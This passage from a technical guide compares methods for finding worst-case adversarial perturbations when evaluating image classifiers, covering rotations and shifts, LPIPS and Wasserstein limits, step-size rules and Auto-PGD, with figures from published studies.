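After fixing the radius, an evaluator needs a method for finding the most damaging change within it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual choice, but it fails badly on some types of change, where extra iterations barely help. The right method depends mainly on the number of attack parameters and on how easily the attack can return to the permitted set after a step.

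### Rotations and translations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked image classifiers by rotating and shifting whole pictures. This attack has only three parameters: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. It moves the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

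The study allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. It compared three ways of finding the worst transformation. The gradient search starts from a random transformation and takes 200 PGD steps, each 1% of the parameter's range. "Worst-of-10" draws ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the model performs worst. The grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, for a total of 775.

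The table shows the accuracy that each search left on ordinary models, counting forward and backward passes together.

| Search | Passes per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 1 | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 400 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

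On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search did about as well as a single random transformation. The search starts from a random transformation, so its 200 steps added almost nothing. Worst-of-10 beat it on all thirteen models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, using a fortieth of the passes. One of these models, trained on randomly rotated and shifted ImageNet images, had 66.1% accuracy under the gradient search and 66.0% with no attack.

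A larger iteration count would probably not have helped. Two hundred steps of 1% are enough to cross the whole range of each parameter twice, so the search could have reached any transformation. The obstacle was the shape of the loss. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for individual images, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stays there. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that fooled a model often fell in several separate bands, with angles it classified correctly in between.

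Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs inside an L∞ ball ended at many different points with similar loss, so it hardly mattered which peak a run reached. It matters a great deal with rotations and shifts, perhaps partly because they have few parameters. A search that can change thousands of numbers will usually find some direction that still raises the loss, but a search over three numbers can easily reach a point where no direction does.

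Worst-of-10 works well on images where many transformations fool the model. If 20% of the permitted transformations do, ten random draws will miss all of them only 11% of the time. If 1% do, ten draws will miss them 90% of the time, and the evaluator needs a grid. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few transformations that fooled the model, while a sizeable minority had 20% or more.

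The wrong search can also reverse a comparison between models. Under the gradient search, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model kept 62.7% accuracy and a model trained against L∞ attacks kept 33.2%. Under the grid search, the ordinary model kept 2.8% and the L∞-trained model kept 6.0%. Someone who ran only the gradient search would wrongly conclude that L∞ training makes a model much worse at handling rotations.

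Engstrom and colleagues tested whether rotating and shifting images lowers accuracy only because part of the picture leaves the frame and the model loses information it needs. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new models on the bordered images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to under 7% on CIFAR-10 and about 15% on ImageNet.

A grid can miss damaging transformations that lie between its points. The angles here are 2° apart, but the ImageNet shifts are a fairly coarse 12 pixels apart. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds more errors than PGD for rotations and translations. It also reports checking some of its experiments with a finer grid of 7,500 transformations, which lowered accuracy only slightly. An evaluator can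 run the same check on a few hundred images before settling on a grid.

Grid search also combines well with gradient methods when an attack has parameters suited to each. Engstrom and colleagues combined a grid search over rotations and shifts with PGD over L∞-bounded pixel noise. The accuracy lost to the two kinds of change was roughly additive.

### Attacks with thousands of parameters

The size of a grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With five values per parameter, it has 125 combinations for three parameters and almost 10 million for ten. The Elastic attack in ImageNet-UA has a horizontal and a vertical displacement for every pixel, or about 100,000 parameters. That is too many for a grid search, and random sampling does poorly too.

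Kaufmann and colleagues compared a randomised grid search, with 1,000 forward passes per image, against their usual gradient search. The random search left a UA2 of 74.1%, compared with 7.2% for the gradient search. The gradient search also needed fewer passes, at most 200, because the eight core attacks run for 80 to 100 iterations. The paper reports only one average for each method and doesn't name the model, so we can't tell whether the gap is similar for every attack. The random search's result is about what one would expect from hardly searching at all, since four other models in the paper averaged between 56% and 75% with random, unoptimised attack parameters.

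A simplified example shows why random sampling fails here. Suppose an attack has 10,000 parameters, each of which can be +ε or −ε. Each parameter raises the loss by ε if its sign is right and lowers it by ε if its sign is wrong. The gradient gives every correct sign at once, so one step raises the loss by 10,000ε. In a random draw, about half the signs are wrong and the effects mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of 100ε up or down. The best of 1,000 draws would raise the loss by about 320ε, and the best of 30,000 by only about 400ε. With three parameters, there are only eight combinations of signs, and ten random draws find the best one 74% of the time.

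The choice of search method depends on the number of attack parameters, not the number of pixels that change. A rotation moves nearly every pixel but has one parameter. Some attacks have an intermediate number of parameters. Polkadot, one of the extra attacks in ImageNet-UA, places coloured circles at random points and uses gradient search to optimise only their sizes, so the only way to search over their positions is to restart the attack with new ones. No published comparison covers these intermediate attacks well, so an evaluator should run both kinds of search and count an image as robust only if neither finds a successful attack.

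Kaufmann and colleagues left out attacks that need brute-force search, partly to keep the benchmark fast. A good UA2 score is therefore no evidence that a model can handle rotated images, and an evaluator who cares about rotation has to test it separately.

### Limits set by a perceptual distance

Each PGD step ends with a projection, which is trivial for an L∞ ball but has no simple formula for LPIPS, the perceptual distance based on a neural network's responses φ(x). The set of permitted inputs under LPIPS is complicated and non-convex, and even the best direction for a step is hard to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that handle these problems differently.

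The first, Perceptual PGD (PPGD), keeps the structure of PGD and approximates each part. It runs as follows.

1. Add faint random noise to the image.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Find the direction that raises the loss fastest for a given LPIPS distance.
4. Scale the step to an LPIPS length of η and take it.
5. If the image is now outside the limit, project it back approximately, then return to step 2.

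Step 3 relies on a linear approximation. Let J be the table of derivatives that gives the change in every entry of φ for a small change in every pixel value. A small step δ then has an LPIPS length of about ‖Jδ‖₂, and the problem becomes

maximise gᵀδ over δ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

The solution points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. For example, suppose an image has two pixel values that affect the loss equally, but the LPIPS network is ten times as sensitive to the first. The direction is then (0.01, 1), so nearly all of the step goes into the second pixel value, where it adds little perceptual distance.

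For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 pixel values, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, which makes it far too large to invert. PPGD therefore solves JᵀJδ = g with the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess in rounds and only requires multiplying JᵀJ by one vector at a time. Each product takes one forward and one backward pass through the LPIPS network. Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five rounds, so the direction is approximate even where the linear model is accurate.

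The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), lets the search leave the permitted set but charges it for doing so. It maximises

L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

Here d is the LPIPS distance, ε is the radius and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when d is at most ε. Suppose the radius is 0.5 and the search has found two images, one at a distance of 0.5 with a loss of 1 and one at 0.7 with a loss of 3. With λ = 0.01, the second image scores 2.998 and the first scores 1, even though the second is outside the radius. With λ = 10 both score 1, and with λ = 100 the second falls to −17.

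Nobody knows the right weight λ in advance, so LPA searches for it. It runs five rounds of gradient steps, starting at λ = 0.01 and multiplying λ by ten after each round that leaves the image outside the limit. Within each round, the step size shrinks from ε to ε/10. If the image is still outside the limit after the fifth round, LPA projects it back once.

Both attacks nest iterations inside other iterations, so "40 steps" means something different for each. In PPGD, each of the 40 steps contains five conjugate-gradient rounds and, if the image is outside the limit, usually two or three projection steps. LPA runs 40 steps in each of its five rounds, or 200 in total. Either attack takes roughly 1,000 passes per image in total, compared with 400 for 200 iterations of ordinary PGD.

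The models had these accuracies under the two attacks, both run at an LPIPS radius of 0.5 measured with AlexNet. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a model on images from a faster version of LPA. The suffix names the network that measured the distance during training, either AlexNet or the model itself.

| Dataset | Training | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PAT-AlexNet | 26.6% | 9.8% |
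| CIFAR-10 | PAT-self | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Manifold regularisation | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT-self | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT-AlexNet | 31.1% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 adversarial training | 22.0% | 0.5% |

An evaluator who ran only PPGD would conclude that the PAT-self model on ImageNet-100 resists perceptual attacks on 29% of images, when the true figure is at most 2.4%. The choice of attack also changes how defences compare. On CIFAR-10, PAT-AlexNet looks three times as robust as manifold regularisation under PPGD, but the two are nearly equally robust under LPA.

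LPA's advantage may come partly from computing the gradient of the classifier's loss more often, and not only from the penalty. LPA computes this gradient 200 times, while PPGD computes it only 40 times and spends most of its passes on the LPIPS network. Running PPGD for 200 steps would help to separate the two explanations, but Laidlaw and colleagues ran it for only 40. Their tests do show that PPGD is very sensitive to the projection step.

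They tried two projections. The bisection method draws a straight line from the altered image back to the original and finds the point where the line crosses the limit, halving the interval ten times. This always gives a permitted image, but usually not the nearest one. Newton's method follows the gradient of the LPIPS distance instead and tries to reach the limit with as small a change as possible. These are the accuracies for one PAT-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100:

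| Attack | LPIPS network | Bisection | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| PPGD | The model itself | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| LPA | The model itself | 39.6% | 53.8% |

Changing only the projection method shifts PPGD's result by 16.5 points when AlexNet measures the distance. It also shifts LPA's result by 14 points in the last row, although LPA projects at most once, at the end. Newton's method gives the stronger attack with AlexNet but the weaker one when the model measures the distance itself, where it also makes LPA weaker than PPGD. Evaluators should therefore run both projections and keep the worse result for each image. The paper's appendix contradicts itself about which projection produced the published figures, describing each as the one used throughout, but the headline 2.4% matches Newton's method.

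A penalty method can produce images that exceed the limit. Some images from the faster version of LPA used for training do so because it makes a single round, raising λ from 1 to 10, and skips the final projection. This does little harm in training, but an evaluation using this version would count errors on images that the threat model doesn't allow.

### Limits set by the Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats an image as piles of brightness and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into another. Under this measure, shifting a picture by one pixel is cheap. For images x and z with the same total brightness, the distance is

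W(x, z) = min over Π ≥ 0 of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, subject to Π1 = x and Πᵀ1 = z

Πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two pixels. The two conditions require the plan Π to start from x and end at z. A radius of 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, introduced the Wasserstein threat model and attacked it with PGD. An exact projection would have required solving an optimisation problem with one variable for every pair of pixels at each iteration. They made the projection faster by adding an entropy term, which favours transport plans that spread brightness over many pixels. They pointed out that the resulting images always stay within the radius, so every adversarial example is valid. The attack cut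 a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1.

The approximate projection keeps images within the radius but often leaves them far too close to the original. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) tested it on two random images that were 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave them exactly 0.5 apart, but the approximate method left them at most 0.437 apart. With a radius of 1.0, the image was already inside the ball and shouldn't have moved, but the method moved it to within 0.555 of the other image. Weakening the entropy term reduced the error until the calculation failed numerically.

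This error repeats at every iteration, so more iterations don't remove it. Suppose each gradient step moves the image 0.01 further from the original and each projection then keeps only 70% of the distance. The image settles about 0.023 from the original, whether the attack runs for 50 iterations or 5,000. The real error isn't a fixed percentage, but Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern. With small steps, the attack hardly reduced accuracy. Steps of 0.1 or 1.0 made progress, but the loss fluctuated and stayed well below what better methods reached. On MNIST with an allowed distance of 0.5, the old attack's images were on average only 0.11 from the originals.

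Wu and colleagues corrected the projection by searching over the plan Π instead of the image. After each gradient step on the plan, the attack must restore two conditions: the total brightness sent from each pixel must equal that pixel's original brightness, and the total transport cost must stay within the budget. The attack enforces the second condition by penalizing transport cost with a multiplier μ.

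1. Choose a value of μ between a lower and an upper bound.
2. Subtract μ times the cost Cᵢⱼ from each entry of the plan, which discourages long moves.
3. Adjust each row so that its entries are non-negative and add up to that pixel's original brightness. A fast standard algorithm does this exactly.
4. If the plan now costs too much, raise μ. If it costs less than the budget, lower μ. Halve the interval each time and repeat.

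About 15 iterations give a projection that is accurate enough in practice. A full transport plan for an ImageNet image would have 23 billion entries, so the attack lets brightness move only within a 5-by-5 neighbourhood, which leaves at most 25 entries per pixel. This excludes some changes that the threat model permits, but every image the attack produces is still within it.

They also tested the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. At each iteration it finds the permitted plan that would raise the loss most if the current gradient held everywhere, then moves part of the way towards it. Because the set of permitted plans is convex, any point between two permitted plans is permitted too. In iteration t the attack moves a fraction 2/(t + 1) of the way, so there is no step size to tune.

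These are the accuracies of one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which scored 94.8% on unaltered images, at three of the radii they tested:

| Search | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate projection, 2019 setting | 93.0% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Approximate projection, best working setting | 89.9% | 78.3% | 65.6% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 33.5% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Exact projection | 30.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% |

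At a radius of 0.005, Wong and colleagues' attack at its original setting left accuracy at 85.7%, while the attack with exact projection left it at 3.4%. The exact attack lowered accuracy about as much at 0.005 as the 2019 paper had reported at 0.1, a radius twenty times as large. Frank-Wolfe came within four percentage points of the exact attack at every radius, and each of its inner iterations ran two to three times as fast.

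The weak attack also made a failed defence look effective. Wong and colleagues had released an MNIST model trained on their own attack. At a radius of 0.5, it kept 86.5% accuracy under that attack, compared with 40.1% for an ordinary model, but the exact attack reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. At a radius of 0.1, the trained model did worse than the ordinary one, with 1.1% accuracy against 63.4%. A model trained on the Frank-Wolfe attack kept 59.7% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 under the strongest attack.

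The search method even produced what had seemed to be a property of the threat model. Wong and colleagues observed that Wasserstein changes follow the shapes in a picture, whereas L∞ changes also affect the background. Wu and colleagues found that their exact attack moves brightness at only a few pixels, without following the shapes. When they increased the entropy term in their Frank-Wolfe attack, the changes followed the shapes again.

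The new attacks move brightness between pixels, which can push a pixel above the maximum value of 1. In one test on MNIST, the exact attack produced values as high as 4.1. Clipping these values would remove brightness and leave the Wasserstein distance undefined, so Wu and colleagues added a final projection that enforces both the pixel maximum and the Wasserstein limit. This weakens the attack, raising accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 from 42.6% to 63.4%. The CIFAR-10 table includes the projection for the new attacks but not for the old one, so the real gap is, if anything, larger.

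On the MNIST model that Wong and colleagues trained, the same correction made the Frank-Wolfe attack fail. Accuracy under the attack rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5, but true robust accuracy can't rise with the radius. The exact-projection attack reduced accuracy to about 1% across that range.

### Projection or penalty

PGD is the simplest choice when exact projection takes little compute, as it does for a norm limit on the attack parameters. Every image it produces is valid, and the evaluator has no penalty weight to tune. When projection is hard but the permitted set is convex, the evaluator can look for other variables that make it easy, such as the transport plan, or use Frank-Wolfe. Frank-Wolfe doesn't suit LPIPS, because a point between two permitted images may lie outside the limit.

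For a non-convex limit, a penalty method is often the better search, because it needs only the gradient of the distance and can pass through images outside the limit on the way to one inside it. The evaluator must then allow for several rounds with different penalty weights and check every final image against the radius. That check separates LPA from attacks that use a penalty but no hard limit, such as Xiao and colleagues' warp. A general constrained solver such as PWCF is another option when neither method works well.

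Evaluators can test an approximate projection in a few minutes. It should leave an image inside the limit unchanged and move one outside the limit onto the boundary. Recording how much of the radius the attack uses also helps. If the average is 0.11 out of an allowed 0.5 and the model's predictions are still correct, that is a strong sign that the projection is limiting the attack.

The table lists a reasonable search method to try first for each type of change, and the unit for counting that method's effort before converting it to passes through the model.

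| Type of change | Search method | Unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and translation | Grid search, or random sampling if queries are scarce | Transformations tried, one forward pass each (775 in the grid above) |
| Rotation and translation plus pixel noise | PGD combined with a grid | Grid points × PGD iterations |
| Warps, snow, JPEG coefficients and other changes with many parameters and a norm limit | PGD on the attack parameters | Iterations, one forward and one backward pass each (80 to 100 in the core of ImageNet-UA) |
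| Changes within an LPIPS limit | LPA, with PPGD as a second attack | LPA: penalty rounds × steps (5 × 40). PPGD: steps × conjugate-gradient and projection steps |
| Changes within a Wasserstein limit | PGD on the transport plan with exact projection, or Frank-Wolfe | Attack iterations × inner iterations (about 15 inner) |
| Word substitution | Search over lists of candidate words | Queries to the model |

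## Setting step size, iterations and restarts

An iteration count is hard to interpret without a step size. Fifty iterations with a step size of 0.0001 can move an attack parameter by at most 0.005, while five iterations with a step size of 0.01 can move it ten times as far. An evaluator therefore has to choose the two together, then decide where to start the search and how often to repeat it.

### Checking how far the attack can travel

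An attack's maximum travel is its step size α times its number of iterations T, which is the distance it covers if every step points the same way. Dividing by the radius gives the travel in radii:

r = αT / ε

An attack that starts at δ = 0 can't reach the edge of the permitted set unless r is at least 1. If it starts at a random point, the worst δ may be up to 2ε away, so r should be at least 2.

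Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against an attack with a radius of 8 out of 255, a step size of 2 and 7 iterations. This attack can move a pixel value by at most 14, or 1.75 radii, so a pixel that starts 8 below its original value can end no more than 6 above it. If the best value for a pixel lies at one edge of the allowed range, about one random start in eight is too far away to reach it. The network kept 50.0% accuracy under this attack and 45.8% under 20 iterations with the same step size, which can move a pixel value by 5 radii. The longer travel may explain only part of the drop, because extra iterations also give the attack more chances to change direction.

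The same check works on attack parameters. This table applies it to the 2023 ImageNet-UA settings that Kaufmann and colleagues published:

| Attack | Norm | Step size | Iterations | Medium radius | Travel in radii, medium | Travel in radii, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on pixels | L∞ | 0.004 | 50 | 4/255 | 12.75 | 6.38 |
| Pixel | L2 | 1 | 100 | 5 | 20.00 | 10.00 |
| JPEG | L∞ | 0.0024 | 80 | 3/255 | 16.32 | 8.16 |
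| Glitch | L∞ | 0.005 | 90 | 0.05 | 9.00 | 6.43 |
| Wood | L∞ | 0.005 | 80 | 0.05 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| Gabor | L∞ | 0.0025 | 100 | 0.04 | 6.25 | 4.17 |
| Kaleidoscope | L∞ | 0.005 | 90 | 0.1 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Elastic | L2 | 0.003 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Snow | L2 | 0.1 | 100 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Seven of the nine attacks pass easily. At the medium radius, Elastic can reach the edge from the centre but can't cross the whole set, and Snow can't reach the edge from the centre. In the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, at the medium setting, Elastic travels only 0.72 radii and Wood only 0.88.

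These ratios assume that each step has exactly the listed length α. Under an L∞ limit, every parameter moves by α, as in ordinary PGD, while under an L2 limit the parameter vector as a whole moves a distance of α. The published settings don't include how the attacks scale their gradients. If an attack multiplied the raw gradient by α instead, the distance it moved would depend on the size of the gradient.

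The starting point also affects how far an attack must travel. Kaufmann and colleagues start from random parameter values, which may already lie much of the way from the center of the allowed region to its edge. In an L2 ball with thousands of dimensions, a uniformly random point lies almost on the edge, and its direction from the center is nearly at right angles to that of any particular target. A target on the edge is then about 1.4 radii from the start, which is still farther than Elastic or Snow can travel at the medium radius.

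A low ratio suggests that the attack may be weak but doesn't prove it. Snow reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.1% accuracy at the medium radius despite its short travel, while unoptimised random snow had barely affected a similar model, so many adversarial examples evidently lie within the attack's reach. Kaufmann and colleagues also say they chose their step sizes through extensive sweeps. The ratio matters more for models that stay fairly accurate under attack. For example, a ConvNeXt trained against L∞ attacks kept 30.2% accuracy under Snow, and longer travel might lower that figure.

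An evaluator can test the warning by comparing measured accuracy at different radii. If the Snow attack starts near zero and its steps have the listed length, it can reach a norm of at most 10, which is the benchmark's low radius. Raising the radius to 15 or 25 would then allow images that the attack could not produce, and measured accuracy would hardly change. In that case, the evaluator should increase the step size or the iteration count and run the attack again.

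A high ratio doesn't prove that an attack is strong, either. PGD on pixels can travel 12.75 radii, but it was far too weak against DINOv2.

### Choosing the step size

A step can also be too large. Under an L∞ limit, a step of 2ε or more moves every pixel value with a non-zero derivative to one end of its allowed range at each iteration, so the attack never tests the values in between. The best step size is usually well below 2ε and well above the minimum that the travel check allows.

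*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared six step sizes from ε to ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 150 iterations and the best of ten random starts. All six passed the travel check, since even the smallest step could cover 2 radii in total. The best step size on average was ε/10 for L∞ attacks, ε/4 for L2 and ε/2 for L1, so a fraction that works well for an L∞ attack may not work as well for one with an L2 limit.

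Steps rarely all point the same way, so real travel is usually shorter than the maximum. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran into this when they restricted attacks to a random subset of an image's dimensions. With some standard step sizes, their attack never reached the limit, so its effective radius was much smaller than ε. They derived a new step size by treating the attack as a random walk. If T steps of length α point in unrelated directions, the typical distance from the start is α√T, not αT. Reaching an L2 limit then requires

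α = ε / √T

They doubled this for safety. With 100 iterations, the doubled rule gives a step of 0.2ε and a maximum travel of 20 radii.

Godfrey and colleagues call the random-walk assumption almost certainly false, since successive gradients are usually related. It still gives a useful pessimistic estimate to compare with the maximum. At the medium radius, if steps were unrelated, Elastic would move only 0.12 radii from its starting point and PGD on pixels would move 1.8.

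Their rule for L∞ attacks divides the step by a further 4.36 on full-size ImageNet images, because a few of the 150,528 pixel values will drift much further than the rest. This ensures that at least one value reaches the limit ε, but under the same random-walk assumption, a typical value would move less than half of ε, even after the doubling. An L∞ attack generally needs to move most pixel values a long way, so it's safer to leave out the extra division.

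Kang and colleagues used a similar rule in the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, but for a different reason. It gives the best guaranteed rate of progress on a class of convex problems, though attacks on neural networks aren't convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The rule was α = ε/√T for the Lp, JPEG and Elastic attacks. For Fog, Gabor and Snow it was α = √(0.001/T), because the range of their parameters doesn't depend on ε. Training used 10 iterations, or 30 for Elastic, and evaluation used 200.

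Under both rules, changing the iteration count also changes the step size:

| Iterations | Step, Lp, JPEG and Elastic | Maximum travel | Step, Fog, Gabor and Snow | Maximum travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32ε | 3.2ε | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.18ε | 5.5ε | 0.0058 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.14ε | 7.1ε | 0.0045 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.07ε | 14.1ε | 0.0022 | 0.45 |

Going from 50 to 200 iterations halves the step size and doubles the maximum distance the attack can travel. The two runs are therefore different searches, not one search stopped at different points. Kang and colleagues found only minor differences between them, but the longer run may do worse on a particular image because it follows a different path. Adding iterations is guaranteed not to weaken an attack only if the step size, starting point and all other settings stay the same and the attack keeps its best result.

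For Fog, Gabor and Snow, the evaluator should compare travel with the parameters' range instead of with ε. If a parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.1, 200 iterations can raise it only to 0.55.

The example commands in Kang and colleagues' released code don't follow the step-size rule in their paper. One runs an L∞ attack with a radius of 16, 100 iterations and a step size of 1, where the rule gives 1.6. Another trains against the Elastic attack with a radius of 8, 30 iterations and a step size of 1, where the rule gives about 1.46. Both pass the travel check, at 6.25 and 3.75 radii, but anyone who copies them will run a different attack from the one in the paper.

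No fixed rule suits every model. A sensible way to choose the step size is to fix the iteration count, then try several step sizes whose total travel (step size times iterations) ranges from 2 to about 40 radii, running each on a few hundred images. This search should be repeated for every model, because the step size that works best on an ordinary network may work poorly on an adversarially trained one.

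### Letting the attack adjust its own step

Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the method, which starts with large steps to explore the permitted set and then shortens them to refine the best point. The user sets only the number of iterations, N.

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole set.
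2. Take a gradient step and project the result. Combine three quarters of this move with one quarter of the previous move, then project again.
3. Keep a copy of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss hasn't improved since.
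5. After halving the step, return to the saved point and continue from there.

With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack explores with its initial step size for at least 22 iterations, then can shorten the step at increasingly frequent checkpoints. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220. The loss therefore rises more slowly in a long run but ends higher, and stopping a 1,000-iteration run after 100 iterations gives a worse result than a run designed to last 100.

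Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. The versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum (the blending in step 2). Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy loss and on 37 with a margin loss. The exceptions were mainly models with masked gradients, where a constant step size of 2ε worked best. An evaluator who suspects masking should therefore add a run with that step size.

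With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD was modestly stronger on average, leaving 54.0% accuracy compared with 54.8% for the PGD version that was most often the strongest. Switching that PGD version to a margin loss lowered accuracy to 50.4%, so on these models the choice of loss mattered more than the step schedule.

Cross-entropy fails when a model is extremely confident. If the model gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent and rounds to zero. Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which uses the model's raw scores, or logits:

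DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 4, the loss is −2/6, or −0.33. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the model far more confident but leaves the loss unchanged. The formula needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work for a binary classifier.

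AutoAttack runs four attacks in order and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. The first is a single run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. The second is Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, which pushes the model towards a chosen wrong class. It runs once for each of the nine wrong classes the model scores highest. The third is FAB, a minimum-distortion attack, also with nine targets. The fourth is Square Attack, a random search that makes 5,000 queries and uses no gradients. The first three attacks use gradients and take 100 iterations per run.

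AutoAttack's combination of attacks protects against failures that no number of iterations would fix. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.5% accuracy, while the targeted version left 0.0%. Over 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and more than 10 points lower in 13. In the exception, it was 0.03 points higher than in the original evaluation, which used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

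### Using Auto-PGD on attack parameters

Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD on L∞ and L2 limits around images. The algorithm itself needs only a loss, a gradient and a projection, so it can search over attack parameters δ instead of pixels. An evaluator would need to make these changes:

1. Take the gradient with respect to δ and project δ onto its own limit, as PGD does in ImageNet-UA.
2. Set the first step to the width of the permitted set in the units of δ. That is 2ε when ε limits δ directly. For the 2019 Fog, Gabor and Snow attacks, it would be the full range of the parameters.
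3. Put parameters with different units on a common scale, because the algorithm uses one step size for all of them.
4. Fix any random elements, such as the positions of snowflakes, for the whole run. Auto-PGD decides when to halve its step by comparing losses between iterations, and new snowflakes at each iteration would change the loss for reasons unrelated to δ.

The DLR loss needs no change because it depends only on the model's scores. FAB measures distance in pixels and Square Attack samples changes to pixels, so an evaluator would have to modify both to search for δ instead. Running Auto-PGD alone on a warp or snow attack is therefore not equivalent to running AutoAttack and shouldn't be reported as AutoAttack.

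Auto-PGD's large first steps may also be unsuitable for these attacks. A step of 2ε on a warp field could fold parts of the image over each other, and the gradient there may not lead to stronger warps. Running ordinary PGD with a moderate step alongside Auto-PGD, and keeping whichever result is worse for the model on each image, would guard against this.

### Why attacks beyond Lp norms may need more iterations

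In an ordinary L∞ attack, each parameter changes one pixel value. The parameters of a warp or weather effect interact, which could slow the search in several ways. Researchers have tested few of these possibilities directly.

There is more evidence for Elastic than for any other attack. The 2019 version blurs the raw displacement field with a filter 25 pixels wide, so each raw displacement can affect the warp at up to 625 positions. To move one part of the image far, many neighbouring displacements must point in a similar direction. Kang and colleagues gave Elastic 30 iterations in training instead of 10 because they found it harder to optimise. They made this judgement while setting up the experiments, and their published check compares 50 and 200 iterations, not 10 and 30.

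Smoothness penalties could have a similar effect. Xiao and colleagues' warp penalizes differences between neighbouring displacements, so a displacement that raises the classification loss may lower the overall objective until its neighbours move too. The work on ImageNet-UA doesn't directly test this explanation or the next three.

Parameters may also differ greatly in how much they affect the loss. For example, the 2019 Gabor attack adjusts the orientation and bandwidth of its noise. If the loss is 100 times as sensitive to one as to the other, a step of fixed L2 length goes almost entirely into the sensitive parameter and can repeatedly overshoot its best value while the other barely moves. Sign steps move both by the same amount, so they can't suit the step to each parameter's range.

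Some transformations contain discontinuous operations, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, which the attack has to replace with smooth approximations. The gradient is then computed for a slightly different image from the one the model receives, so some steps will go in the wrong direction.

The last possible cause is the length of the calculation between δ and the image. An algorithm generates the fog by starting with a coarse grid and repeatedly adding finer detail. A parameter at the coarse level affects much of the picture, while one at the finest level affects only a few pixels, so their gradients can differ widely in size. A single step size is then again a compromise.

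The settings in the 2023 benchmark only partly fit these explanations. The eight core attacks on ImageNet use more iterations than PGD on pixels, but several of the extra attacks use fewer, including 40 for Whirlpool, which twists the image, and 30 for FBM, which overlays layers of noise. On CIFAR-10, Snow uses 20 and Elastic uses 30. Smoothing can even make the search easier. Kaufmann and colleagues added a blur to their colour-changing HSV attack because it improved the optimisation. An evaluator should therefore check each attack separately for convergence instead of giving every non-Lp attack the same larger count.

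### Starting points and restarts

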